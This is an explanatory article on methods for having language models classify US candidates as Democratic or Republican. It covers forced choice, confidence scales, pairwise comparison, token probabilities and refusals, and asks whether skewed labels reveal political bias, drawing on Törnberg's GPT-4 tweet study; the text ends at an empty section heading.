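# How language models classify candidates as Democratic or Republican, and what the labels show about the models' political leaning

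## How a model is asked for a candidate's party

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can classify American politicians as Democrats or Republicans. A user supplies a tweet, a name, a photograph or a short description, and the model returns one of the two words, called the party label. The politician's actual party is called the ground truth. Social scientists value this method because labelling thousands of texts with a model costs far less than using human readers. When a model gives one party's label more often than the ground truth warrants, some observers take this as a sign that the model is biased towards that party.

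A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers first fit the function to an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which simply continues text and may follow a question with more questions. Further training turns it into a tuned model, which acts as an assistant. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, describes how this was done for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Annotators then ranked the model's outputs, and further training made it more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

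Most people use a tuned model through a consumer app, while researchers usually use the API, which lets developers send text to a model from their own programs. The model can behave differently in an app because the app adds instructions, so asking for a candidate's party there tests the model and the instructions together. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put such instructions at the start of every conversation, and updates to them do not apply to the API. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the app's safety instructions changed how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. The instructions for another model, published as Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), permit it to decline a one-word answer about contested issues or figures and require it to treat politicians of every side the same way. A senator's party is hardly contested, so the rule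 on one-word answers may seldom matter when the user gives a name, but it could matter more when the user asks for a guess.

### Party, ideology and vote

A question about a candidate's party has a correct answer, because party membership is a matter of record. Where the candidate stands between liberal and conservative is a matter of degree, which political scientists have to estimate (from votes in Congress, for instance). A moderate Democrat may be closer to a moderate Republican than to the left of the Democratic party. A question about whom the model would vote for has no correct answer, because it is a request for a preference. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024 for their preferences directly, using survey questions about the presidential election, immigration and abortion.

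We can't infer a model's political leaning from its skill at naming candidates' parties. By leaning, we mean a stable tendency to favour one side in what the model says, judges or chooses. A Democratic pollster, for example, can identify every Republican in the Senate, rank them by how conservative they are, and vote for none of them. A model's mistakes in naming parties might still tell us something about its leaning, but whether they do depends a good deal on how the researcher asked.

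### Forced choice between two words

The most common design allows only two answers. Törnberg told GPT-4 that it would see posts by American politicians from the two months before the 2020 election. The prompt asked for an educated guess, allowed only "Democrat" or "Republican", and told the model to "just make your best guess" when the party was unclear. With this kind of prompt, the model assigns a party even to tweets that give no sign of one, such as a tweet about a friend's funeral.

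The order of the two party names in the prompt can affect the label. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, notes that models can favor whichever option comes last, or lean toward agreement. Törnberg's instruction names the Democrats first, so a model that favors the last option would answer "Republican" too often. Rewording the task as a yes/no question introduces another bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others strongly inclined to "no". A model inclined to "no" will label too many authors Republican when asked "Is this author a Democrat?" and too many Democratic when asked "Is this author a Republican?" The usual remedy is to run every item both ways and average the results.

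Then there is temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters when the program picks the next token. Take an invented tweet: "Our rural hospitals are closing and families drive two hours to see a doctor. We have to fix this." Suppose that a model, under a forced choice, gives "Democrat" a probability of 0.6 and "Republican" 0.4. At temperature T the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With T = 1 nothing changes, and about six runs in ten come out Democratic. With T = 0.2 the exponent is 5, and the Democratic share becomes

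0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88.

At a temperature close to zero, every run gives "Democrat". Five identical answers at a low temperature can look like certainty even when the model assigns the two parties nearly equal probability. Törnberg ran each tweet five times at a temperature of 0.2 and five times at 1.0. Mean accuracy was almost the same at both, which suggests that few of his tweets were as evenly balanced as the invented one.

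A model may break the rules by answering that it cannot tell, which counts as a refusal. The researcher must then drop the case, score it as an error, report it separately or ask again. Peng and colleagues prepared a second prompt for refusals. Dropping refusals can skew the share of labels each party gets, even when every label is correct. Suppose a model is given 50 tweets from each party, labels every Democratic tweet correctly, refuses to label 20 of the Republican tweets and labels the other 30 correctly. Then 50 of its 80 labels, or 62.5%, are Democratic.

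Software can also restrict a model's output to the listed options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated survey responses. Restricting the output did best on most of the surveys. On the 2016 American vote, it scored about 0.15 higher than the popular method of reading first-word probabilities, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The models were imitating individual voters, which is a harder and vaguer task than naming a senator's party, so the methods may rank differently when models label candidates.

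### Scales, and permission not to know

When a model must choose between Democratic and Republican, its answer doesn't show whether it is guessing or nearly certain. Asking it to rate its confidence as well can help distinguish the two. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, label ordinary users of Debate.org and Reddit as Democratic or Republican and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. They measured the accuracy of the labels with F1, on which random guessing would score 0.5 here. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from around 0.5 for its least confident labels to above 0.8 for its most confident ones.

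The researchers also used the confidence scores to combine labels from several texts by one person. They compared a plain majority vote, an average weighted by confidence, and a vote among only the most confident labels, which performed best in 10 of 12 comparisons. On Reddit comments about general topics, GPT-4o scored 0.606 for single texts and 0.799 for users. A study that keeps every forced label therefore mixes guesses with real inferences, and the share of guesses depends on how many texts in the sample give few clues to the writer's politics.

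Another way to ask is to let the model abstain. With "can't tell" as a third option, the same model might give the hospital tweet probabilities of 0.7 for "can't tell", 0.18 for "Democrat" and 0.12 for "Republican". "Democrat" is still 1.5 times as likely as "Republican", but the most likely answer is now "can't tell".

The midpoint of a scale is a poor substitute for an option to abstain, because it can be read in several ways. On a scale from 1 (surely Democratic) to 7 (surely Republican), a 4 could mean that the candidate seems moderate, that the clues conflict, or that there are no clues. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research that found this ambiguity in human respondents' answers, and its own design omits the middle category but allows refusals.

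Models also use number scales unevenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to score political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the answers clustered on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B rated most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity. An average of such scores depends heavily on which digits the model favours. On agree/disagree scales, models also tend to agree, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models pick up a user's political vocabulary, adds open-text answers partly for that reason.

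Studies disagree about how much the format of a question affects a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, reviews one study in which choices became closer to random after the researchers corrected for the order and lettering of the options, and another in which cultural effects grew stronger without closed choices. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) replaced a three-way forced choice with ratings from 1 to 5, using GPT-5.4 on 50 characters and 500 scenarios, and found much the same pattern of results. But that study asked how fictional characters manage their feelings, and a model is less likely to withhold an answer about that than about politics.

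### Comparing two at a time

Instead of judging each politician alone, the model can see a pair and pick the one more likely to be a Republican. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then turns many such contests into a score z for each politician, so that the chance of i winning against j is

P(i beats j) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ)).

A text with a one-point lead over another wins the comparison about 73% of the time. Order matters here too, since a model may favour the first or the second text regardless of content. Licht and colleagues ran different orderings and averaged the results. Cost also limits the number of comparisons. A set of 500 tweets makes 124,750 pairs, so the researcher has to choose a sample. Human coders are more reliable when they compare pairs than when they rate texts directly. For prompted models, Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons performed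 better than raw scores, but generally not better than scores corrected with the model's probabilities.

Pairwise comparison suits ideology better than party. Bradley–Terry scores only have meaning relative to one another, so a ranking from most Democratic to most Republican has no natural cutoff between the parties. The researcher must choose one, and the share of politicians assigned to each party depends on that choice.

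### Reading the probabilities

A researcher with the right access can read the model's probability for each answer directly instead of sampling answers. For the hospital tweet under the forced choice, the probabilities are 60% for Democrat and 40% for Republican.

For the same tweet, the same model can answer "Democrat" every time, answer "can't tell" most of the time, or favor "Democrat" by a mild 60 to 40, depending on how the researcher asks the question and reads the answer. These differences grow over many tweets. With a hundred tweets like this one, fifty from each party, forced choice at a temperature near zero gives a hundred Democratic labels, while the probabilities average 60% Democratic. If the model may abstain and the researcher takes its most likely answer, no tweet gets a party label.

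For base models, the probabilities of the possible answers are often the only practical reading. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models follow instructions too poorly for their written answers to be interpretable, so researchers ranked the listed options by probability. Probabilities are less reliable for tuned models, which may open with "Based on the tweet" or "I can't". In those cases, the probability of "Democrat" as the first word describes a reply the model would not write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-word probabilities heavily misrepresent the text that tuned models write, and warned particularly about sensitive subjects, where refusal is likely.

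The researcher also has to decide which tokens count. "Dem", "democrat" and "Democratic" may all stand for one answer. Ahnert and colleagues added the probabilities of such variants together, but the method was still fragile. They reversed the options or replaced them with letters, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, agreement reached 0.27 with first-word probabilities, 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 with free text classified afterwards.

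Researchers are also losing access to temperature settings and token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. With such models, researchers can repeat the question and count the answers, but they cannot use token probabilities to see how close the model was to giving a different answer, or reproduce Törnberg's two settings. They can still do both with models whose weights are public.

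### Free text, labelled afterwards

The last method lets the model write freely about the author's politics, and a second system then labels the answer. This is the closest method to ordinary use, but it moves the hard decisions to the labelling stage. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) used an automatic stance detector. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three other language models as judges: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a judge has to choose a party, it must assign one even to a balanced answer, and any skew in the judge is attributed to the first model. Using several judges from different developers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since they may share the same skew.

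Changing the format of a question can reverse a model's answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave models the propositions from a popular political quiz, first as multiple choice and then with a request for free text that took a clear stance. The models often took opposite sides on the same proposition in the two formats, and their free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian. Small changes in wording also changed the free-text answers. The same difficulty applies to inferring a model's leaning from the party labels it gives, although the paper tested opinions rather than labels.

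The usual argument is that a model leans Democratic if it labels more politicians Democratic than really are. This relies on a label skew, which is the share of labels that go to a party minus that party's true share of the cases. For the hospital tweets, the claim that the labels skew Democratic is true, weakly true or meaningless, depending on the method. Even a skew that appeared with every method could come from a stereotype, a sensible guess or patchy knowledge rather than a political preference.

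## What a skewed set of labels can and cannot prove

Suppose a model labels 500 tweets, 250 by Democrats and 250 by Republicans, with these results:

| Author's party | Label "Democrat" | Label "Republican" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 235 | 15 | 250 |
| Republican | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Both | 260 | 240 | 500 |

The model gets 460 of the 500 labels right, an accuracy of 92%. Its recall, the share of a party's authors that it labels correctly, is 94% for Democrats and 90% for Republicans. Democrats make up 50% of the authors but receive 52% of the labels, so the label skew is 2 points towards the Democrats.

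When a model labels every case, the skew is the number of errors in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by the number of cases, here (25 − 15)/500. A model that mislabeled 125 authors in each party would have no skew, but it would be no more accurate than random guessing.

Forty errors is also a small number. If each error were equally likely to fall on either party, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is weaker still when several tweets come from one person, because a model may make the same mistake about each of them. Törnberg's 500 tweets all came from senators, with an average of at least five per senator.

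Many papers report macro F1 instead of accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a convenient formula for each party's F1: twice the number of correct labels, divided by the sum of the labels given to that party and its true cases. For the Democrats this is 470/510, or 0.922, and for the Republicans 450/490, or 0.918. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.920. (Some papers use the same name for a different formula, and Opitz notes that the results can differ by as much as 0.5.)

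Neither accuracy nor macro F1 shows the direction of a model's errors. If the parties in the table traded places, both scores would stay the same, but the skew would be towards the Republicans. Models with similar scores can also produce very different counts. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted how often news articles and party manifestos appealed to values such as security. Their classifier found 28% too many appeals with one set of cutoffs for turning probabilities into labels, but came within 1% of the right total with another set that gave the same macro F1.

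### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one answer. Imagine that the model reduces each tweet to a single number, the strength of the evidence that its author is a Democrat. Democrats' tweets score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the model answers "Democrat" whenever the number passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the groups. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

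d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of Democratic authors the model labels "Democrat", and F is the share of Republican authors it labels "Democrat". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. In the example, H is 0.94 and F is 0.10, which gives z-values of 1.55 and −1.28. So d' is about 2.84 and c is about −0.14. A d' of zero would mean the model was guessing. A negative c means the model labels an author "Democrat" when the tweet is evenly balanced.

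The same c can have quite different causes, so it doesn't by itself establish the model's political leaning. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives a formula for where an ideal judge would put the cutoff, based on how common each case is and how bad each error is. By that formula, the c in the example fits a judge who expects about 60% of the authors to be Democrats and treats both errors as equally bad. It also fits a judge who expects an even split but treats missing a Democrat as about 1.5 times as bad as missing a Republican. The two judges give identical labels, but the first is acting on a belief about the sample, while the second's unequal weighting of errors might reasonably count as a preference. Researchers who train animals on two-choice tasks have a related problem. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains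 that a shift in an animal's choices may come from what it perceives or from how it decides, and that a simple task can't separate the two.

The value of c also depends heavily on the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open-weight base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14. Changing the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78, more than five times the bias in the worked example. c may vary less in larger models, but a value measured with one prompt reflects that prompt as well as the model.

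Both formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out in the two groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials. The spreads were unequal in all three, and more unequal in the tuned models than in the base model. Values of d' and c calculated from one pair of rates are therefore approximations.

### The choice of baseline

The size of a skew, and even its direction, depends on the mix of parties in the sample. Yeste and Rosso explain why: a count of labels includes both the cases that the classifier finds and its false alarms. If p is the true Democratic share, the model in the example gives "Democrat" to a share of

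0.94p + 0.10(1 − p).

The skew in a model's labels depends on the sample's party mix as well as the model's error rates. For example, a model that labels 94% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans "Democrat" gives that label to 18.4% of a sample that is 10% Democrats, a skew of 8.4 points towards the Democrats. If the sample is 90% Democrats, the same model gives the label to 85.6%, a skew of 4.4 points towards the Republicans. The skew changes direction when Democrats make up 62.5% of the sample, so it makes little sense to compare skews between studies with different party mixes. Recall for each party, the share of its politicians that the model labels correctly, is a better comparison.

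A researcher who knows the error rates can calculate the true share from a count. For the mostly Republican sample, (0.184 − 0.10)/(0.94 − 0.10) gives the true share of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extends this kind of correction to more than two labels, which would cover a design that allows "can't tell" as an answer. But the correction assumes that the error rates stay the same in the new sample. When Yeste and Rosso applied it to different groups of documents, it inflated some differences between groups up to 3.9-fold because the classifier's error rates varied across groups.

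Label skew compares the share of candidates a model assigns to each party with the true shares in the sample, so that it reflects only the model's errors. Some researchers use equal shares as the baseline instead. The two baselines are the same if the sample has as many Democrats as Republicans. Otherwise, a model that labeled every candidate correctly would look biased when compared with equal shares.

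An even split between labels is easier to justify as the expected result when the input contains no information. One method replaces the text with a blank or "N/A" and treats any departure from an even split as bias. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this method assumes an even split is the right answer when there is no text to classify. For party labels, whether that is true depends on where the texts come from. Törnberg drew the same number of tweets from each party but didn't include this in the prompt. If Democratic senators wrote most of the eligible tweets, guessing "Democrat" would have been sensible for senators' tweets in general but would still have skewed the labels in his sample.

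The electorate is a third possible baseline, but it is usually the wrong one for candidates. In a district that votes 70% Republican, the ballot may still list one Democrat and one Republican, so a candidate picked at random is equally likely to be either, even though the Republican will usually win. Voter registration is a better baseline for studies of ordinary voters, but many people register with neither party, and a forced choice between the two excludes them.

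### Guesses, stereotypes and gaps in knowledge

A skew too large to be due to chance has at least five possible explanations: the model's prior, a demographic stereotype, uneven knowledge of the two parties, selective refusal and a political preference. Several may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

A prior is how likely a model takes each party to be before it weighs the evidence. As with the hospital tweets, a model that gives each of 100 empty messages a 55% chance of being by a Democrat, and always gives its best guess, answers "Democrat" 100 times without preferring Democrats. This is also the most accurate strategy. If 55 of the messages really are by Democrats, it gets 55 right, whereas answering "Democrat" at random 55% of the time would get about 50.5 right on average. People may guess the same way, since the crowd workers and political scientists in Törnberg's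 study also answered "Democrat" too often.

If a prior causes the skew, the skew should be largest where the texts give the fewest clues, and it should change when the prompt states the true share of each party. But the size of that change is hard to interpret. Laubrock compared the models with an ideal judge who fully trusts the stated share. The base models shifted 6% to 51% as much as this judge, while five of the six tuned models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. A tuned model's skew could therefore disappear or reverse because the model adjusts too much to the stated share.

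Another test is to give the model blank inputs, but the labels it chooses can reflect both a prior about the parties and a habit of favouring one answer word. That habit varies a good deal. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured answer biases in 12 open-weight models and tested whether each correction worked with other models, prompts and datasets. A correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers to another model or prompt, and in 22% of transfers to another dataset. A researcher who wants to measure a prior with blank inputs therefore has to use the same model and prompt as in the main study, and vary the answer words too.

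A model that relies on a demographic stereotype guesses a person's party from traits it infers, such as race, so the skew in its labels depends on who is in the sample. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) uses a sample of North Carolina voters in which 73.3% of the Black voters and 20.4% of the White voters were registered Democrats. Suppose a model labelled every Black voter a Democrat and no White voter a Democrat. Given 100 voters from each group, it would use the label 100 times when about 94 of the 200 were Democrats, a skew of only 3 percentage points. It would still be wrong about every White Democrat and every Black voter not registered as a Democrat. In an all-Black sample, the same rule would overstate the Democratic share by 27 points, and in an all-White sample it would understate it by 20.

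If a model relies on stereotypes, its labels should skew in opposite directions for different groups, and they should change when the researcher changes only the name or the photograph. An overall skew can hide this pattern completely. Forced labels also can't distinguish an exaggerated stereotype from a reasonable guess, because a model that puts a Black voter's chance of being a Democrat at 73% and one that puts it at 99% both answer "Democrat".

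If a model recognises more candidates from one party than the other, its labels can be skewed even when its guesses favour neither party. Suppose it recognises 90 of 100 Democrats and 70 of 100 Republicans, and guesses at random for the other 40. On average it will answer "Democrat" 110 times out of 200, or 55%. If it instead answered "Republican" for everyone it didn't recognise, the share would fall to 45%. The direction of the skew therefore depends on how the model labels candidates it doesn't recognise, as well as on which party's candidates it recognises more often.

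A prior also affects labels most when the politicians are obscure. A researcher can separate its effect from that of uneven information by comparing Democrats and Republicans about whom the model has equally good, or equally poor, information. In that comparison, the skew from uneven information should disappear, while a skew from a prior should remain among the obscure politicians.

### Refusals as missing data

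Suppose a model can correctly identify the party of every candidate in a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, but leaves 10 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans unlabeled. It gives 90 "Democrat" labels and 60 "Republican" ones. All 150 labels are correct, and 60% are "Democrat".

The skew is 10 points when the labels are compared with all 200 politicians, but zero when they are compared with only the 150 the model labelled, because 60% of those 150 are Democrats. Pipal and colleagues use this kind of comparison to split an error into misclassification, which arises among the labelled cases, and selection, which arises from the choice of cases to label. A study of candidates can always make this split, because the researcher knows the party of everyone the model declined to label.

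Ignoring refusals can distort the results if a model refuses more often for some groups than for others. Pipal and colleagues found such differences, although they studied race, not party. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 19,998 voters who had reported their own race, and allowed it to answer "Unknown". It gave no usable label for 67.5% of White voters, 75.0% of Black voters, 18.2% of Hispanic voters and 29.4% of Asian voters.

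When Haiku labelled someone Black, it was right 95.8% of the time. But only 9.7% of its labels were "Black", in a sample that was 25% Black. The study's coverage figures imply that Black voters made up about 12.8% of the people Haiku labelled. So about 12 of the 15 missing percentage points arose because Haiku left Black voters unlabelled more often than other voters, and about 3 came from wrong labels. Checking the accuracy of the labels, as most studies do, would have missed most of the gap.

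Difficulty explains some of the refusals. Another classifier, pyethnicity, was right about 90.0% of the voters whom Haiku labelled and 66.6% of those it didn't. But difficulty can't explain all of the refusals, because adding a voter's county to the name gave Haiku more information, yet the share it labelled fell from 53.8% to 31.1%. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the county made the request look more like a query about an identifiable person, which safety training may discourage. Candidates are identifiable too, but they are also public figures whose party is on record, so refusal rates for them could be very different.

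The refusals were strongly related to some characteristics, such as age, and hardly at all to others, such as party registration. Black voters who got the answer "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample. Together with the other refusals and some wrong labels, this made the age gap between White and Black voters look 6.0 years larger than it was. Among Black voters without a label, 74.0% were registered Democrats, close to the 73.3% for all Black voters. That is mildly reassuring, but Haiku was asked for people's race, and a model asked for their party may refuse for other reasons.

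Pressing the model to answer doesn't solve the problem. In a trial with 200 voters, a prompt that described the work as academic research raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the labelled names fell from 80% to 61%. The missing labels had turned into guesses, which bring back the prior and the stereotypes. Another wording cut coverage to 1%. Researchers can instead report the number of refusals for each party and calculate the lowest and highest possible "Democrat" shares. In the example with 200 politicians, the share would be 45% if all 50 missing labels were "Republican" and 70% if all were "Democrat", a range that includes an even split.

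### What a preference would look like

A model that favours Democrats will not necessarily use their label too often, although the usual argument assumes it will. It might attribute admirable messages to Democrats and embarrassing ones to Republicans. Given 100 tweets with no party clues, 30 admirable and 70 embarrassing, such a model would answer "Republican" 70 times. With 50 of each, its labels would show no skew, even though its preference determined every label.

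A better test would use pairs of texts with the same party clues, one flattering to its author and the other not. If the model labels the flattering version "Democrat" more often, it associates merit with that party. Even that wouldn't prove that the model favours Democrats when it has a choice to make, since it could be applying a stereotype it learned from one-sided writing.

A researcher can test more directly for a preference by giving the label consequences. One version of the prompt might ask only for each author's party, while another adds that authors labelled Democratic will receive an endorsement. Both versions give the same evidence about each author, so a prior, a stereotype or a gap in knowledge gives the model no reason to change its answers. The model may refuse at a different rate, so the comparison should cover only the authors it labels both times. A preference becomes a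 much more plausible explanation if the model moves doubtful authors towards the Democratic label when that label brings an endorsement, but moves them less readily towards the Republican label when the endorsement goes to Republicans.

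## Labelling politicians from their own words

The party of every member of Congress is on record, so researchers who give a classifier politicians' tweets or speeches can count its mistakes. They did this with much simpler software before language models could do the task. *Read My Lips* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2018) grouped each US senator's speeches by two-year Congress from 1995 to 2014, which gave 1,009 bundles of text. The software reduced every word to its stem, so "vote" and "voted" counted as the same word, and dropped rare stems. Four statistical methods then learned which stems went with which party.

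Three of the methods labelled 73%, 75% and 90% of the bundles correctly on speeches they had not learned from. The fourth, lasso regression, reached 98.3%, but that figure includes speeches it had learned from. As a rough correction, Sapiro-Gheiler suggests that if the method got all of its training cases right, and these were 90% of the total, its accuracy on the remaining 10% was (0.983 − 0.90)/0.10, or about 83%.

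Classifiers trained on a single Congress were also less accurate on speeches from four or more years earlier or later. Some did worse than chance, perhaps because words typical of one party had become typical of the other. When a classifier like this labels too many senators Democratic, the cause must be the words and the training data, because the classifier is only a table of word counts and has no political views.

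### Five hundred tweets by senators

In 2023, Törnberg tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on the harder task of identifying a politician's party from one tweet instead of two years of speeches, with no labelled examples. The tweets were posted by US senators in the two months before the 3 November 2020 election. He removed retweets, replies, tweets with links and tweets of under 100 characters, then drew 250 at random from each party. Very short tweets seldom have much political content, so accuracy on this sample is probably higher than on everything senators post.

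The model made the forced choice described earlier in five runs at each of two temperatures, producing 5,000 labels. The repeated runs help measure how stable the labels are, but they add little evidence about skew, because a model with stable labels mostly repeats the same mistakes about the same tweets.

Ten crowd workers also labelled each tweet through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot without strict quality checks, the workers did no better than chance. For the main study, Törnberg admitted only workers in the United States with MTurk's highest qualification. Each batch of 50 tweets included four easy ones, such as "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!", and he rejected all the answers of anyone who got one wrong. He also rejected work that was no more accurate than chance. GPT-4 still scored higher than these selected workers.

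The preprint had two political scientists as experts, neither of them a specialist in American politics. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, the journal version of the study, used three researchers with PhDs. It also added two classifiers that had learned from 5,000 labelled tweets per party. One was naive Bayes, which counts words, and the other was BERT, a small language model that researchers retrain for each task. The American results in the journal version were:

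| Labeller | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Experts, most common answer | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Crowd, most common answer | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Experts, individual average | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Crowd, individual average | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.792 | 0.791 |

GPT-4 got 33 of the 500 tweets wrong, compared with 70 for the experts' combined answer. Some of the 33 were probably impossible for anyone to label reliably, since the sample included birthday wishes to staff and other messages with no political content.

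### Why the two versions read differently

The two versions give quite different impressions of GPT-4's skew. In the preprint, Törnberg compared the share of answers that went to each party and found that GPT-4, the experts and the crowd all guessed "Democrat" significantly too often. GPT-4's skew did not differ significantly from the experts', but the crowd's was larger. In the journal version, Törnberg cites GPT-4's high macro F1 as a sign that it has no strong bias towards either party, and reports that its answers depart from an even split by only a few per cent.

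A skew can be both small and statistically significant. Suppose GPT-4 answered "Democrat" for 265 of the 500 tweets, a skew of 3 points. With 33 errors in total, it must have labelled 24 Republican tweets "Democrat" and 9 Democratic tweets "Republican". If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time.

Macro F1 is poor evidence of balance here, though. In the most lopsided case possible, all 33 errors would be Republican tweets that GPT-4 labelled "Democrat". The F1 would then be 500/533, or 0.938, for Democrats and 434/467, or 0.929, for Republicans. These average 0.934, the same as the figure in the table, so a macro F1 of 0.934 is compatible with any skew from zero to 6.6 points.

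The scores are more informative for labellers who made more mistakes. With 250 tweets from each party, E errors, and s more errors towards one party than towards the other,

macro F1 = 1 − 500E / (500² − s²).

The skew is s/500. Assuming ordinary rounding to three decimals, the crowd's combined answer had a skew of between 6 and 10 points, and the experts' had a skew of less than 6. These ranges are consistent with the order in the preprint.

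The same calculation gives naive Bayes a skew of between 5 and 8 points, though it can't show towards which party. This classifier learned from equal numbers of Democratic and Republican tweets and only counted words. Its labels were still about as uneven as the people's, and quite possibly more uneven than GPT-4's, so a skew of this size can arise without any political preference.

### Three tweets and the model's reasons

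Törnberg also looked at individual tweets and asked GPT-4 to explain its labels. One tweet described "A friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the country's highest court. It named no one and contained no partisan words. BERT mislabelled it, but GPT-4 and seven of the ten crowd workers answered "Republican". GPT-4 explained that the tweet probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, whom President Trump had recently nominated to the Supreme Court, and that the warm tone suggested support. This inference requires knowing when the senator wrote the tweet, which the prompt supplied, and what was happening in Washington at the time.

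The second tweet was a verse from Psalm 100 about God's mercy. GPT-4 and nine of the ten workers correctly labelled it Republican. GPT-4's explanation was that politicians of both parties can be religious, but Republicans more often stress their faith in public. This is a generalisation about a group, much like the demographic stereotypes discussed earlier, and it will mislabel any Democrat who quotes a psalm, even if it's right more often than not.

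The third message marked Down Syndrome Awareness Month and praised the part that people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten workers guessed "Democrat", probably because they associated the party with disadvantaged groups. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican", with the explanation that Republicans' attention to Down syndrome is sometimes connected to their opposition to abortion. This answer shows that the model did not simply give the Democratic label to every compassionate message.

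All three tweets were by Republicans, and GPT-4 labelled them correctly. They illustrate its knowledge of American politics, but they can't explain its skew, which comes entirely from the tweets it got wrong. Republican tweets that it labelled "Democrat" would be the most useful examples for explaining it.

The explanations may not show why GPT-4 chose a label. It gave the label first and its reasons only when Törnberg asked for them. A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, with the label already in the text, so it would probably give plausible reasons for either label. Törnberg calls the explanations a form of post-hoc rationalisation, and notes that people may also explain their decisions this way.

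A researcher could test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. For example, the prompt could date the first tweet to March 2022, when President Biden's Supreme Court nominee was Ketanji Brown Jackson, who is a mother. If a current model reads the tweet as GPT-4 described, it should then answer "Democrat". If it still answers "Republican", something else determines the label, possibly the model's memory of the tweet.

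### A skew that people share

The experts and the crowd labelled the same tweets as GPT-4, with the same instructions, and their answers were skewed in the same direction. This weakens the case for a political preference peculiar to the model, because whatever misled the people may have misled GPT-4 too. The Down syndrome tweet suggests one possible cause. If Republican senators often write about subjects that readers associate with Democrats, such as health, disability or their local community, even a reader with no political preference will label too many tweets Democratic.

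The comparison with people doesn't completely rule out political bias in the model. The experts and the workers may have leaned towards the Democrats, and a model that learned from people's writing could have picked up the same tendency. A researcher could test this by having Republican and Democratic volunteers label the same tweets. If both groups guess "Democrat" too often, the content of the tweets is the likelier cause. If only the Democrats do, the volunteers' own politics would be affecting their guesses, and the comparison with people would be much weaker evidence that the model is unbiased.

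The instructions didn't mention that the sample was split evenly between the parties, so a prior towards Democrats could still have been reasonable if, as noted earlier, Democratic senators wrote most of the eligible tweets. The prior could also have come from thinking of politicians on Twitter in general. The Senate's make-up would instead have supported a prior towards Republicans, who held 53 of its 100 seats in the autumn of 2020.

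In the example above, a skew of 3 points amounts to only 15 more errors in one direction than in the other. Since each senator wrote several of the tweets, a few moderate Republicans with a bipartisan style could account for most of that difference. Recalculating the skew with one senator left out at a time would show whether they do.

### Tweets the model may have seen before

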